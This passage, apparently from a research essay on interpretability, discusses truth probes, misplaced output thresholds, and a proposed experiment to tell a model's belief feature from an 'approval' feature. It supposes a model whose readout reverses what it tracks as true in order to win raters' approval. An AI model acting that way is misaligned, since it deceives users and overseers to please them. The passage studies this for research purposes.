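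A successful probe may reveal less hidden knowledge than it seems to. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of the gap between probes and models' answers was visible in the output probabilities and came mainly from a misplaced threshold. A model might call every claim false while still giving true claims a higher probability of being true. Researchers should therefore record probabilities as well as verdicts. A misplaced threshold could not explain why a copy ranked "Sydney" above "Canberra", because moving the threshold does not change their order.

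A change in the model's beliefs could also look like a change in the feature's function. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that truth probes may detect what a model believes rather than what is true. If training convinced a model that Sydney was the capital, a belief feature would become active on "Sydney", just as an approval feature would. An experiment could separate the two by naming the group of raters in each training prompt and changing the name during the test. The approval feature's activity should follow the new group's beliefs, while the belief feature's activity should stay the same.

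Small models would make the experiment affordable but might give misleading results. They may be unable to represent facts and raters' beliefs with separate features, as larger models might. Laubrock's models had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and even within that range the effects of post-training differed between models.

The experiment could show what the feature tracks and how the model uses it, but assigning the feature a function also requires a theory of function. Suppose the feature tracks truth accurately and the readout reverses it on every disputed claim. On Millikan's theory, the feature's function is then to track truth. Someone who assigns functions by the final benefit could accept every measurement and still say that the feature's function is to win approval.
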